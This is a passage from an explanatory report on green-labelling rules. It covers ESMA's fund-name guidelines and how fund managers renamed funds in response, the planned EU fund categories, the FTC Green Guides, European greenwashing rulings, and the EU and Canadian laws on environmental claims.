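| "Sustainable" | 80% | The same as for "ESG" | At least 50% in sustainable investments |

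The 80% threshold is weaker than it looks because it counts investments that meet the fund's own environmental or social characteristics, which the manager chooses. If the fund's stated characteristic is a preference for companies with a target for cutting emissions, an airline with such a target counts towards the 80%.

The fossil fuel exclusions leave less room for dispute because they depend on revenue. The fund may not hold a company that earns at least 1% of its revenue from coal, 10% from oil, 50% from gas, or 50% from generating electricity with greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to more than 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. ESMA took these limits from the EU's rules for "Paris-aligned" indexes, which are meant to match the goals of the Paris climate agreement.

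A hypothetical €100 million fund, Alpine Sustainable Equity, promises to favour companies with emissions targets. It has €84 million in such companies, and by its manager's method €46 million of the fund counts as sustainable investment. Three of its holdings have some connection with fossil fuels: €3 million in a gas distributor that earns 70% of its revenue from gas, €2 million in a mining group that earns 4% from coal, and €4 million in a supermarket chain that earns 8% from selling petrol. The gas distributor and the mining group have no emissions targets, and the manager does not count either as sustainable.

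Alpine passes the 80% test with 84%. The supermarket can stay because its petrol sales are below the 10% limit for oil, but the gas distributor and the mining group are over their limits. The fund also misses the 50% minimum for sustainable investments by €4 million. Its manager has at least four ways to comply:

| Name | What the manager has to do |
|---|---|
| Alpine Sustainable Equity | Sell the €5 million in gas and mining shares and put the money into sustainable investments, which raises their share to 51% |
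| Alpine ESG Equity | Sell the same €5 million and buy any shares that the guidelines allow |
| Alpine Transition Equity | Keep every share, but show a clear and measurable path to transition |
| Alpine Select Equity | Nothing |

The manager could also get from 46% to 51% by changing the method for counting sustainable investments, although that would not let the fund keep its gas and mining shares. ESMA found that some funds changed how they identified sustainable investments or calculated the proportion they held. These changes don't prove that managers were gaming the threshold, since a manager might have been replacing a poor method.

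The guidelines don't name the excluded companies, so managers compile their own lists or buy them from data providers. One fund may therefore exclude a company that another keeps. These lists differ less than the rating agencies' scores do, because two analysts are more likely to agree on a company's coal revenue than on how well it treats its staff.

### What the fund managers did

For a December 2025 study of how managers had reacted, ESMA searched the websites of the EU's 25 largest fund managers, which together run €7.5 trillion, for shareholder notices that explicitly mentioned the guidelines. The notices covered 924 funds with €840 billion in assets. About 600 of these funds (64%) changed their names and 530 (56%) updated their investment policies. Roughly 200 did both, while 400 changed only the name and 330 changed only the policy.

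Of the renamed funds, 61% removed every ESG term and another 21% switched to a term with looser conditions. Among funds with "sustainable" or a similar word in the name, 106 dropped the term and 104 replaced it with "ESG". A fund that switches to "ESG" avoids only the 50% minimum and must still exclude the fossil fuel companies.

Almost half of the funds that dropped all ESG terms adopted one of five other words: "Scored", "Screened", "Select", "Advanced" or "Committed". Index funds account for much of this, often because the index they follow had changed its name first. None of the five words is on ESMA's list, so funds can use them without meeting a threshold. A saver could easily assume that a "Screened" fund excludes the companies she objects to. Food companies similarly replaced "natural" with "made with simple ingredients", although some of the renamed funds do screen companies by ESG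 score. ESMA calls the new words a potential problem and plans to monitor them.

The changes to investment policies are more encouraging. Managers added exclusions, mostly the fossil fuel ones, to the policies of 475 funds and adjusted the minimum percentages of 179. But ESMA acknowledges that some managers may have already applied the exclusions without writing them down. For those funds, the change made the policy easier for outsiders to check but did not alter the portfolio.

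ESMA separately analysed the portfolios of 4,017 funds with ESG terms in their names, which held almost €2 trillion. It used lists from Urgewald, a German campaign group, to identify companies over the fossil fuel limits. More than half of the funds held none of these companies. Funds with environmental or sustainability words in their old names held €17.4 billion in them. When ESMA sorted the same portfolios by the funds' new names, the figure was €5.9 billion.

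ESMA calculated that fall of two thirds by comparing the same holdings under the funds' old and new names, so it involved no selling. Funds without an ESG term in their names held €0.2 billion of the excluded companies' shares and bonds before the renaming and €11.1 billion after it. The total for all 4,017 funds was €18.7 billion before and €18.6 billion after, a difference presumably due to rounding. Savers still benefit, because a "sustainable" fund is now less likely to invest in an oil company. The renaming makes no difference to the oil company, because the same funds hold its shares.

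Managers were also more likely to rename a fund when compliance would have meant selling more of its portfolio. Each additional percentage point of the portfolio in excluded companies raised the probability of a name change by about two points. Among funds with some fossil fuel exposure, those run by US-headquartered managers were about 65% more likely to change name than those run by EU managers. There was little difference among funds with no such exposure. ESMA suggests that political hostility to ESG in the United States may have influenced the American firms, which would mean that the guidelines are only part of the reason for the renaming.

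### Did the funds that kept their names get greener?

ESMA's best evidence that funds changed their conduct is a comparison of their holdings over time. Between April 2024, the month before the guidelines came out, and May 2025, funds that kept ESG terms in their names cut their exposure to the excluded companies by more than 40%, or about €5 billion. Funds that removed the terms cut theirs by only about €500 million, much like ordinary funds with no environmental claims.

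The guidelines may not have caused the difference, because managers chose which group their funds were in. Managers who already planned to sell coal and oil shares had more reason to keep the name than those who wanted to hold on to them, so the two groups might have diverged without any guidelines. ESMA also reports that the decline seems to have started before it published the final text. This could mean that the guidelines were unnecessary, or that managers reacted early, since ESMA had consulted on the proposal in 2022 and described its plans in December 2023.

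Withdrawals also complicate the comparison, because investors were taking money out of the funds that kept ESG terms, and a fund that has to repay investors sells shares of all kinds. If a €100 million fund with €2 million in oil companies loses a quarter of its money and sells everything in proportion, its oil holdings fall by 25%, to €1.5 million, but oil is still 2% of its portfolio. ESMA says that outflows explain part of the difference but doesn't say how much.

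The timing of the data is another reason for doubt, because ESMA's main snapshot of portfolios dates from the second quarter of 2025, around the deadline. If a fund had already sold its oil shares to keep its name, the snapshot would show it without them, which would exaggerate the link between holding fossil fuels and changing name. ESMA says it got similar results with portfolios from other dates, so this is probably not a serious flaw. ESMA was also assessing its own guidelines, although it published most of the facts needed to criticise its conclusion.

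The 64% figure is a share of only those funds whose managers announced a change because of the guidelines. It leaves out funds whose managers already complied or ignored the guidelines. Morningstar covered a wider group and at one point counted 880 renamed funds. Its later estimate, which ESMA cites, was 1,450 since January 2024, or about 30% of the funds in scope. In May 2025, the German campaign group Finanzwende counted 674 funds that had avoided the climate rules by renaming. In ESMA's own sample, the number of funds with ESG terms in their names fell from about 4,000 in early 2024 to 3,300 in the third quarter of 2025.

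All these counts suggest that renaming was the more visible response, and a cheap one. A naming rule is meant to stop unsuitable funds from using certain names, and this one appears to have done so. The evidence that it also moved money out of fossil fuels is much weaker.

### From de facto labels to official ones

ESMA's guidelines did not change the regulation, so sellers could still present Article 8 as a mark of quality. On 20 November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this arrangement. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Council agrees position on simpler transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026), the Commission wanted to reduce paperwork and help investors understand and compare funds.

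The proposal created three voluntary categories. "Sustainable" funds would contribute to sustainability goals, "transition" funds would buy companies that are not yet sustainable but are credibly moving that way, and "ESG basics" funds would take account of sustainability in a less demanding way. At least 70% of each fund's investments would have to follow the relevant strategy, and the whole fund would have to respect a list of exclusions.

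The new 70% threshold could be harder to reach than ESMA's 80%, even though it is lower, because it would depend more on criteria set in law. Alpine's 84%, by contrast, consisted of companies that fitted a promise its own manager had written.

Qualifying for the "ESG basics" category would not be very hard. Under the Commission's proposal, a fund could qualify by choosing companies with above-average ESG scores, and the exclusions covered coal but not oil and gas producers in general. Critics think this would give official status to the funds that made "light green" a dubious label. A well-rated oil company could be in a fund with an official ESG category, although ESMA's guidelines exclude that company from any fund with "ESG" in its name. Which companies a fund could choose would also depend on the rating agency, since the agencies disagree.

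The case for "ESG basics" is its modest name. Thousands of Article 8 funds do something about sustainability but not a great deal, and a category whose name makes this clear may be better than one that lets them pass as green. That depends on whether savers notice the word "basics" as well as "ESG".

The "transition" category caused the larger dispute. E&E News' *EU governments approach political deal on updates to green finance rules* reported broad support among member states for a compromise, and the governments agreed their position in June 2026. Parliament's economic committee agreed its own in September. Both positions would have let a fund include companies opening new oil and gas fields, on certain conditions.

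Eurosif (2026), an association for sustainable finance, described the committee's version. The company had to put at least 20% of its capital spending into activities in the EU taxonomy, the official list of green activities. It also had to spend more on those activities than on fossil fuel expansion, have a plan to cut emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys, and phase out any coal power.

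An oil company that invests €10 billion a year could meet the spending conditions with €2.1 billion for wind farms, €2 billion for new oil fields and €5.9 billion for keeping existing fields running. Its plan to cut emissions could leave out those from customers burning its oil, which make up most of an oil company's emissions. Eurosif wanted a test of the company's overall strategy instead. The environmental group WWF went further and argued that companies opening new fields or building coal plants should be excluded from the category, in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *ECON committee backs smaller SFDR scope and opens transition category* (2026).

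This disagreement is about what "transition" means. The category exists to finance companies that are not green yet, and an oil company that spends a fifth of its budget on wind is changing more than one that spends nothing on it. But it is odd to say a company is moving away from oil while it is still exploring for new oil.

Eurosif also objected that the "sustainable" category no longer required investments to do no significant harm, and that the draft had no criteria for funds with social goals. Both institutions wanted to let some funds sold only to professional investors opt out. WWF pointed out that a professional investor can be a small local pension scheme with nobody to check a fund's claims, so it has to take them on trust nearly as much as a private saver does.

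Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 19 November 2026, which the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026) confirmed the next day. The agreement keeps the three categories, according to Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026). It also keeps the 70% threshold, according to Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026), a Turkish news report. Renew Europe says the deal cuts the documents for clients to two pages and ends a requirement for firms to report fourteen indicators of harm across all their products.

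If a fund uses sustainability disclosures but does not meet the criteria for a category, the deal also requires its manager to say so in a disclaimer. This might deal with some of the "Screened" and "Committed" funds, at least those that advertise their use of ESG scores. The disclaimer will help less if it appears below the button that customers click to buy, as California Naturel's notice about silicone did.

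Parliament and the Council of member states still have to adopt the text formally, and it will apply two years after publication. If the EU publishes it in early 2027, funds will not have to follow the new rules until early 2029. As of December 2026, Articles 8 and 9 and ESMA's guidelines on names therefore remain in force.

### Britain and the United States

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) designed official labels from the start. Since July 2024, funds have been able to use one of four labels: "Sustainability Focus" for assets that are already sustainable, "Sustainability Improvers" for assets that could become so, "Sustainability Impact" for funds that aim at a measurable effect, and "Sustainability Mixed Goals" for a combination. At least 70% of a labelled fund's assets must be invested in line with its sustainability objective. The manager must choose assets using a robust,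 evidence-based standard, and someone independent of the investment process must assess whether the standard is good enough.

The labels are voluntary, but a UK retail fund without one may not use "sustainable" or "impact" in its name. It can use other environmental or social terms if it explains why it has no label. The FCA has no list of banned industries like ESMA's, so a manager can argue for holding a gas company but has to produce a standard that justifies it. Such a standard is closer to what savers mean by "sustainable" than a revenue limit is, but it takes more work to check. Managers were slow to adopt the labels at first, partly because they had trouble writing objectives that met the FCA's requirements.

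The American rule is older and requires less. Since 2001 the SEC's names rule has required a fund whose name suggests a type of investment, with a word such as "bond" or "Japan", to put at least 80% of its assets in such investments. In September 2023 the SEC extended the rule to names that suggest investments with particular characteristics, including "growth", "value" and ESG terms. A manager must define these terms in the prospectus consistently with plain English or established industry use, check the holdings at least quarterly, and normally correct a shortfall within 90 days.

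The SEC set no exclusions and did not define "sustainable". It had proposed to stop funds from using ESG terms if they gave ESG no more weight than other factors, but dropped this from the final rule. In March 2025 it postponed the compliance dates by six months, to June 2026 for larger fund groups and December 2026 for smaller ones.

Under the American approach, Alpine's manager could define a sustainable company as one with a target for cutting emissions. The fund would then have 84% of its money in sustainable companies, above the 80% threshold, and could probably keep its name without selling its holdings in the gas distributor and the mining group. Meeting the threshold does not protect a fund whose other investments make its name misleading, so the SEC could still object to the remaining 16%. In Britain the same fund would struggle to get a "Sustainability Focus" label, because even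 its own manager counts only 46% of its money as sustainable investments.

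## What must a company show before calling a product green?

Regulators of green advertising mostly ask what buyers take a claim to mean and whether the seller can prove it, because a bottle of shampoo, unlike a sustainable fund, has no portfolio they can compare with a percentage. The US government has published advice on this since 1992. European courts have recently gone further, and since September 2026 the European Union has banned some green claims outright.

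### The American Green Guides

The Green Guides are the Federal Trade Commission's advice on environmental claims. The current edition, *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), treats a generic, unqualified claim such as "eco-friendly" as deceptive in nearly every case. Buyers are likely to think the product has far-reaching environmental benefits, and some may think it does no harm at all. Hardly any seller has evidence for all of these readings, so the claim misleads even if the product is better than most.

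Suppose buyers take "eco-friendly" on a doormat to cover its materials, the factory's energy, packaging, transport and disposal. Even a maker with a 90% chance of proving each of these would have only a 59% chance of proving all five, if the chances are independent. The maker could never prove that the mat does no harm, because making it uses energy and material. A vague claim can help a seller who pleads puffery in an American court, but it is harder to support under the Guides because each additional meaning needs its own evidence.

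A seller can qualify a green claim by naming the specific benefit. "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" is acceptable if the explanation is prominent, the whole product apart from minor parts is recycled, nothing else in the advertisement implies more, and using recycled material makes the product better for the environment overall. If the maker ships recycled fibre across an ocean to replace local wool, "eco-friendly" could be false even though the statement about recycling is true.

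The Guides also cover true statements that give a false impression, such as labeling a rug "50% more recycled content" when its maker had raised the recycled share from 2% to 3%. In another example, an advertisement shows a laser printer in a bird's nest in a forest, with the words "Buy our printer. Make a change." The ad never mentions the environment, but the FTC thinks buyers would take it as a broad environmental claim.

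A seal of approval also counts as a generic claim unless it shows what the certifier checked. The certifier must also be as independent as it appears. In one of the FTC's hypothetical examples, outsiders hold most of the seats on a certifier's board, but industry members can veto any change to its standards. The agency considers the certifier's "Certified Non-Toxic" seal deceptive. In 2011 the FTC settled with a business that sold "Tested Green" certificates to anyone who paid $189.95 or $549.95, without testing anything.

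The Guides come close to setting thresholds for a few narrower words. A seller can call a package "recyclable" without qualification only if at least 60% of customers or their communities have access to suitable recycling facilities. "Degradable" means the whole item breaks down within a year of ordinary disposal.

The Guides are not themselves law. If the FTC sues a seller who ignored them, it still has to prove that the advertisement was deceptive under the FTC Act. They still matter, partly because some states have written them into their own laws. In California, a seller accused of false green advertising can defend itself by showing that it followed the Guides.

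The Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides give no specific advice on "sustainable" or "natural". In its notice announcing the 2012 edition, the agency explained that it had too little evidence to give general advice on either term. A company that replaces "eco-friendly" with "sustainable" is therefore no longer covered by the specific advice, although the general ban on deception still applies. The FTC also kept its advice short on carbon offsets, which are payments for cutting or absorbing emissions somewhere else. Sellers must not count the same reduction twice or sell one that the law already required, and they must disclose if the reduction is at least two years away. The FTC worried that more detailed advice would soon be out of date and might amount to setting environmental policy.

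The 2012 edition of the FTC's Green Guides still seems to be current, though a revision is overdue. The commissioners voted 4–0 in December 2022 to ask the public for comments, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Seeks Public Comments on the Green Guides* (2022). The lawyers Mon and Rogers (2025) reported that no new version had come out by March 2025. On its website, the FTC still describes broad green claims as difficult to substantiate, "if not impossible".

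### Four European rulings

European courts have ruled on green claims under a general EU law against misleading consumers, which requires traders to have evidence for their factual claims. Four rulings from 2024 and 2025 show what a company needs beyond good intentions.

The campaign group Fossielvrij ("Fossil Free") sued the Dutch airline KLM over 19 statements, most of them from a campaign called "Fly Responsibly". The District Court of Amsterdam (2024) found 15 of them misleading. One was a poster at Schiphol airport showing a child on a swing in front of water and mountains, with the words "Join us in creating a more sustainable future". KLM had not explained what the environmental benefit was or how flying with KLM would produce it. The airline had more information on its website, but in ruling on a similar slogan in a video, the court held that this did not stop the slogan from being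 misleading.

Other statements were more specific but too optimistic. KLM called alternative jet fuel "a promising solution" when it made up less than 1% of the fuel the airline used. It described a passenger flight on synthetic kerosene as an important milestone, but later told the court it had made no more such flights and had none planned. Its "CO2ZERO" scheme let passengers pay towards planting forests or buying alternative fuel. The name suggested that passengers could cancel out their emissions, but the judges found no direct link between a passenger's payment and the effect of her flight.

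KLM may still use the word "sustainable" if it explains what the word means, and it may advertise its ambitions if it does so honestly and concretely. It doesn't have to warn passengers that flying is not sustainable. The court ordered no corrections because KLM had already dropped the advertisements. KLM had to pay only about €18,000 in costs.

One of the four statements the judges allowed is hard to tell apart from the poster. In it, KLM called on the whole industry to work together and invited readers "to join us in making aviation more sustainable". The judges found that this made no claim about KLM or its products. They may be right, but a traveller would probably get the same impression from both invitations. KLM promised even less in the one the judges allowed, so vaguer wording can help a company in court in Amsterdam as well as in New York.

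"Climate neutral" is easier to clarify than "sustainable" because it has two main possible meanings, that the company avoided the emissions or that it paid for offsets. In 2021, the German sweet maker Katjes advertised in a trade newspaper that it had been producing all its products "climate-neutrally" since that year. It had relied on offsets, which readers could learn by scanning a QR code that led to the website of ClimatePartner, a firm that calculates companies' emissions and arranges offsets.

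Two lower courts sided with Katjes, according to the law firm Bardehle Pagenberg's *The “klimaneutral” decision of the German Federal Court of Justice*. One thought that people in the food trade already knew about offsets. The other thought that ordinary consumers did too, and that a QR code was enough where space was limited. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed in June 2024. Mayer Brown's *German Federal Court of Justice on advertising with an ambiguous environmental term* (2024) summarizes the ruling as saying that advertising with such a term is generally lawful only if the advertisement itself explains it. The judges reasoned that offsetting emissions is not equivalent to cutting them, and that environmental advertising appeals to people's emotions on a subject most of them know little about.

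This requires a company to explain its claim, and the judges did not examine the quality of the offsets. A company with worthless offsets could have met this requirement by printing "through offsetting" next to the claim. On the day of the ruling, ClimatePartner said it had introduced new labels and would no longer offer the "climate neutral" one, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Federal Court of Justice restricts advertising with climate neutrality*.

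Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, won a case against a coach company that sold carbon offsets to its passengers. The company had stated the price but obscured how much carbon dioxide the payment would offset. The agency had also forbidden the company to tell Belgian consumers that coaches were the most environmentally friendly means of transport.

**Apple.** The next German case did depend on the quality of the offsets. Apple had advertised some of its watches with the line "The Apple Watch is our first CO2 neutral product". The Frankfurt Regional Court prohibited the line on 26 August 2025, according to *Greenwashing allegations* by the law firm Pohlmann & Company. Apple said it had cut most of the watches' emissions. It offset the rest with a forestry project in Paraguay, but the leases on 75% of the project's land were due to expire in 2029.

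The judges thought consumers would expect the carbon to stay in the trees until about 2050, in line with the Paris climate agreement. Apple could not prove that the landowners would renew the leases, so the offsetting "was only guaranteed until 2029", according to the court, as quoted in ESG News' *German Court Rules Against Apple’s ‘CO2-Neutral’ Watch Advertising*. Probably few people buying a watch have the year 2050 in mind. EU law allows judges to decide what an average consumer expects without a survey, which is quicker than the American arguments over survey design but relies more on the judges' own assumptions. The concern about the trees is still reasonable whatever buyers expect, because much of the carbon could return to the air if somebody fells them in 2030. The ruling was not final when Galaxus, an online retailer, reported it, and it applied only in Germany.

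**TotalEnergies.** Three environmental groups sued the French oil and gas company for telling household energy customers that it aimed to be "a major player in the energy transition" and to reach carbon neutrality by 2050, "together with society". In October 2025 a Paris court found that these statements could lead customers to believe that buying from TotalEnergies helped build a low-carbon economy in line with the Paris agreement. But the company was following its own scenario, in which it kept investing in oil and gas, and it had not told customers that this departed from what scientific bodies recommended. The court ordered the company to remove the statements. It rejected other complaints, including those about the company's descriptions of natural gas and biofuels.

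TotalEnergies had presented these statements as ambitions. The Paris court compared them with the company's investment plans, which did not support them. An American court might well have dismissed "a major player" as puffery.

### What the EU now forbids

The European Union's Empowering Consumers Directive, which has applied since 27 September 2026, turns much of this case law into written rules. Several of these rules blacklist practices, making them illegal in all cases. A regulator does not have to show that a blacklisted practice would have changed anyone's decision to buy.

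The blacklist includes generic claims, which the directive defines as written or spoken environmental claims with no clear and prominent explanation on the same medium, such as the same package or advertising spot. "Climate-friendly packaging" is a generic claim. The ban does not cover "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" because that claim is specific, but the company still needs evidence that it is true.

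A company can use a generic claim such as "green" without explaining it only if it can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance". The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) lists three ways to do so. The product can hold the EU Ecolabel, hold an officially recognised national or regional ecolabel such as the Nordic Swan or Germany's Blue Angel, or reach the top grade under another EU law, such as class A for energy use. The performance has to match the claim. A class A fridge can be called "energy efficient", but a product with the EU Ecolabel cannot be called "biodegradable" if the criteria for that kind of product don't cover biodegradability.

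An ecolabel alone is not enough to justify calling a product "sustainable", "responsible" or "conscious", because the directive treats these words as covering social matters, such as wages, as well as the environment. Lawmakers have in effect accepted Gallie's point that a word of praise can have several parts, and have stopped sellers from claiming all of them after proving only one.

The directive is stricter than the courts on carbon offsets. It bans any claim based on offsets that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on emissions. Katjes could no longer make its claim lawful by adding an explanation beside it, nor could Apple by securing leases until 2050. Such a claim must be based on the product's own life cycle, for example on a cleaner production process. Companies may still advertise that they pay for forest projects.

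This ban applies to products but not to whole companies. An airline cannot call a flight climate neutral on the basis of planting trees, but whether it can call itself climate neutral on that basis depends on the general rules against misleading consumers. Passengers may not notice the difference, especially if the airline sells only flights.

Authorities judge promises about the future case by case, because these are not on the blacklist. A company that advertises "net zero by 2040" needs a detailed and realistic public plan with measurable, dated targets and the resources to meet them. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to read the findings. The European Commission suggests a check every year or two. It accepts a QR code that leads to the plan, but the explanation of a generic claim must be on the package itself.

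Finally, a sustainability label must come from a public authority or be based on a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, consult experts and stakeholders about them, admit any trader that meets them, and be able to withdraw the label. A company may run the scheme behind its own label if a legally separate body monitors compliance. But each scheme chooses its own requirements, so even an independently monitored label could have a very low standard.

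### One shampoo bottle

Suppose a company sells a shampoo called Meadow in France and Germany. The shampoo has no official ecolabel. Only the bottle contains recycled plastic, and the company pays for tree planting to offset its emissions. Its marketing department also designed a round badge with a leaf on it.

| On the bottle | Under the directive | What the company could print |
|---|---|---|
| "Eco-friendly" | Illegal without an explanation or an official ecolabel | "Made with 100% renewable electricity", if true |
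| "Made from recycled material" | Illegal, because it suggests the whole product | "Bottle made from 100% recycled plastic" |
| "Climate neutral" | Illegal, because it rests on offsets | "We pay for tree planting", with no claim about the shampoo's emissions |
| Leaf badge reading "Green Promise" | Illegal without a certification scheme | The badge of a scheme that certifies the shampoo |
| "Net zero by 2040" | Depends on the plan and the independent checks | The same words, with a link to both |
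| "No microplastics" | Legal if true, while some rival shampoos contain them | The same words, for now |

The company may have to drop its claim that the shampoo contains no added microplastics, even if the formula stays the same. The EU is due to ban added microplastics from most rinse-off cosmetics in October 2027, and the directive forbids sellers to present something the law requires of every such product as a special feature of their own. The claim helps shoppers today, but it will be illegal once every shampoo has to comply.

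The name "Meadow" and a picture of a forest are harder to judge. A brand name, even a registered trade mark, can be an environmental claim, but only if buyers are likely to associate it with an environmental benefit. A picture with no words cannot be a generic claim. CosmeticOBS, a cosmetics industry news site, gives a green colour and the image of a tree as examples. But the European Commission warns that shoppers might mistake a leaf next to a statement about natural ingredients for a quality mark, which would make it an uncertified label. A designer who removes every word and keeps the forest avoids the blacklist, though a court could still find the package as a whole misleading.

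"Organic" would be risky too. Food that meets the EU's organic farming rules can use words such as "bio" and "eco" without an ecolabel, because those rules take precedence. Shampoo is not food, so Meadow cannot rely on this exception.

Outsiders can check compliance with part of the new rules fairly easily. A competitor can read the bottle to see whether there is an explanation next to "eco-friendly". Checking whether the plastic is recycled is harder and probably requires the company's purchasing records.

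These rules are less well matched to what buyers care about. Much of a shampoo's effect on the climate comes from heating the water used to rinse it out, so "Bottle made from 100% recycled plastic" can be specific, true and legal while describing a small part of that effect. Nothing on the blacklist stops a company from choosing its most flattering fact to advertise, although the Green Guides advise sellers not to imply that a negligible benefit is significant, and European courts could reach the same result under the general rules.

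### Late laws and a missing one

An EU directive requires governments to pass laws, and a company normally breaks a new rule only once its own country has adopted it. The deadline for adoption was 27 March 2026. In May the Commission opened proceedings against 20 of the 27 member states for missing it, including France, Spain, Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands, but not Germany or Italy. The 20 states had two months to reply, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*.

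Shoppers in a country that is late in putting the directive into national law still have some protection. Courts there can apply the older law against misleading consumers, as the Amsterdam court did to KLM, and must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can. France had also banned phrases such as "environmentally friendly" on products under an earlier law on waste. But without the blacklist, a regulator may have to argue about what each claim meant to buyers, which the blacklist was supposed to make unnecessary.

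The directive gives no extra time for old stock. Shops with non-compliant bottles can cover the claims with stickers or put up corrections next to the shelf, and authorities may take reasonable efforts into account. No fine or court ruling under the new rules seems to have been reported in the first ten weeks, but such cases move slowly.

A second EU law, the Green Claims Directive, was meant to settle how companies prove the specific claims that remain legal. The Commission's March 2023 proposal would have required most companies to have scientific evidence for an environmental claim and an independent verifier's approval before using it. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, after objections about the burden on very small businesses, and the final round of negotiations did not take place. The Cradle to Cradle Products Innovation Institute, a certification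 body, calls the proposal "now withdrawn" in *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition* (2026), but the Commission does not seem to have formally withdrawn it. It is safest to call the proposal stalled. It has never become law, so no company has to follow it.

Meadow's maker can therefore print "100% recycled plastic" without anyone's approval, but it needs evidence in case an authority asks for it. EU law sets no general method for producing that evidence.

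### Canada's proof requirement

Canada tried to write the burden of proof into its competition law. Since June 2024, a company that advertises a product's environmental benefits must base the claim on an "adequate and proper test". A claim about the benefits of a whole business, such as "our operations are carbon neutral", needed "adequate and proper substantiation" under an "internationally recognized methodology". The company has to prove that it meets these requirements. The maximum penalty for a first violation is C$10 million or three times the benefit gained from the claim, whichever is greater. If the benefit can't be calculated, 3% of worldwide revenue replaces the second figure. From June 2025, private groups could also ask to bring cases before the competition tribunal.

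Canada's Parliament did not define "internationally recognised methodology". The Competition Bureau later said it would probably accept a method recognised in at least two countries. That made the requirement easier to meet but also weaker, because a company could choose the most lenient method that any two countries recognised.

The government partly reversed the law through its November 2025 budget, arguing that the rules had created uncertainty for investors and led some companies to slow their environmental efforts. It dropped the reference to international methodology and limited the right of private groups to bring cases. Companies still need a proper test for claims about products and adequate substantiation for claims about a business.

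### Do strict rules silence honest companies?

The Canadian government's argument is a version of an old objection. The sustainability news site Trellis raised it in *Are the FTC Guidelines Killing Green Marketing?*, within weeks of the 2012 Green Guides. A company that has really cut its emissions may decide that advertising the fact is not worth the legal risk. Its customers then cannot reward it for the cuts, and it has less reason to make more.

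Small companies have the most reason to object to these requirements, because proof costs about the same however much they sell. Suppose a proper study of a shampoo's emissions costs €30,000, and a green claim lets the maker earn an extra 50 cents a bottle. A company that sells 2 million bottles earns an extra €1 million, which easily covers the study. One that sells 20,000 bottles would earn only an extra €10,000, so it doesn't make the claim, even if its shampoo is cleaner.

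Fossielvrij asked the Amsterdam court to ban all future KLM advertisements similar to the misleading ones. The court refused because nobody could say in advance which advertisements would count as similar, and KLM might limit its advertising more than necessary.

Defenders of strict rules can reply that loose rules hurt honest companies too, like the careful oat farmer whose rivals could all print "natural". According to EU guidance quoted by the District Court of Amsterdam, the law helps traders who invest in greener products because it stops their competitors from misleading people. The ban on generic claims also leaves a company with real improvements free to advertise them specifically.

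The public does not always lose when a company stops making environmental claims. When the Canadian law passed, an alliance of the country's largest oil sands companies removed almost everything from its website. The public lost useful information if the alliance had evidence for what it deleted, but otherwise the law worked as intended. Counting how many companies have gone quiet therefore cannot settle the argument without some idea of what they could have proved.

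The reply seems convincing for the EU's ban on unexplained generic words, since a company can comply by adding a sentence explaining the word, which it should be able to do anyway. It is weaker for Canada's original law, which set large penalties and required a method that nobody had defined. An honest company could have had good evidence and still not known whether it was the kind the law required.

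## Did enforcement produce meaningful standards or box-ticking?

In food, funds and advertising, enforcement has changed wording and paperwork more clearly than it has changed products. General Mills took "natural" off its oats without requiring farmers to stop spraying, and WisdomTree rewrote its prospectuses to match the data it was already buying. Researchers have studied the same pattern in workplaces, company accounts and pollution control, and have found some rules that seem to work.

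### Procedures, audits and loopholes

Organisations often adopt a department or procedure because outsiders expect it, whether or not it improves the work, as Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations*. A hospital with a safety committee looks well run, which helps it attract money and staff. If the committee's rules get in the way of treating patients, the hospital can keep the committee and let the doctors carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Nobody has to lie for it to work, as long as managers assume that everyone is acting in good faith and avoid looking too closely.

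Goldman's missing ESG questionnaires look like an example of decoupling, in which a firm's formal procedure becomes separated from its real work. That work may still be good, and the SEC accepted that Goldman had researched the companies in other ways.

In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, which is mostly about Britain, the accounting scholar Michael Power explained why sending in an auditor can fail as a remedy. An auditor seldom has the time or knowledge to judge a surgeon's operations, so she checks whether the hospital has a system for judging them. The hospital then has a reason to produce records that an auditor can read, even if writing them takes time away from patients. Power argues from examples and does not measure how often this happens. His argument fits the ESG cases fairly well, since regulators could count missing questionnaires much more easily than they could judge an analyst's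 thinking. It fits organic farming less well, because inspectors visit the farms and test some of the crops.

Firms can also follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The legal scholar Doreen McBarnet called this creative compliance in her studies of tax and company accounts, some written with Christopher Whelan. In the 1980s, British companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts in their group accounts, and the law defined a subsidiary partly by whether the parent owned more than half of the shares. A company could keep a £100 million loan out of those accounts by borrowing through a business in which it owned exactly 50% and a friendly bank owned the rest, provided it also avoided formal control of the board. The company would then look safer to investors than it was, without having broken the rule.

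Threshold rules invite creative compliance because firms can see exactly how to stay just outside them. ESMA's list of regulated words is one such rule, and the funds that renamed themselves "Screened" or "Select" fall just outside it. A regulator could replace the list with a general duty not to mislead savers, which would be harder to sidestep. But managers would ask what the duty requires, and the regulator's answers would gradually become another list.

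### When judges accept the paperwork

Box-ticking is more useful to organisations when courts accept it as compliance, and the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that they often do. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not tell employers how to comply, so they developed their own measures, such as written policies, complaint procedures and formal evaluations. Once these were common, lawyers and judges began to treat them as signs of a fair employer. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates help decide what it means.

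*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a follow-up on the same data, describes the method. The researchers took every fiftieth opinion from about 51,000 in a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how each judge had treated 45 kinds of policies and procedures. A judge "deferred" to a policy by using it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without asking whether it worked or despite strong evidence that it didn't.

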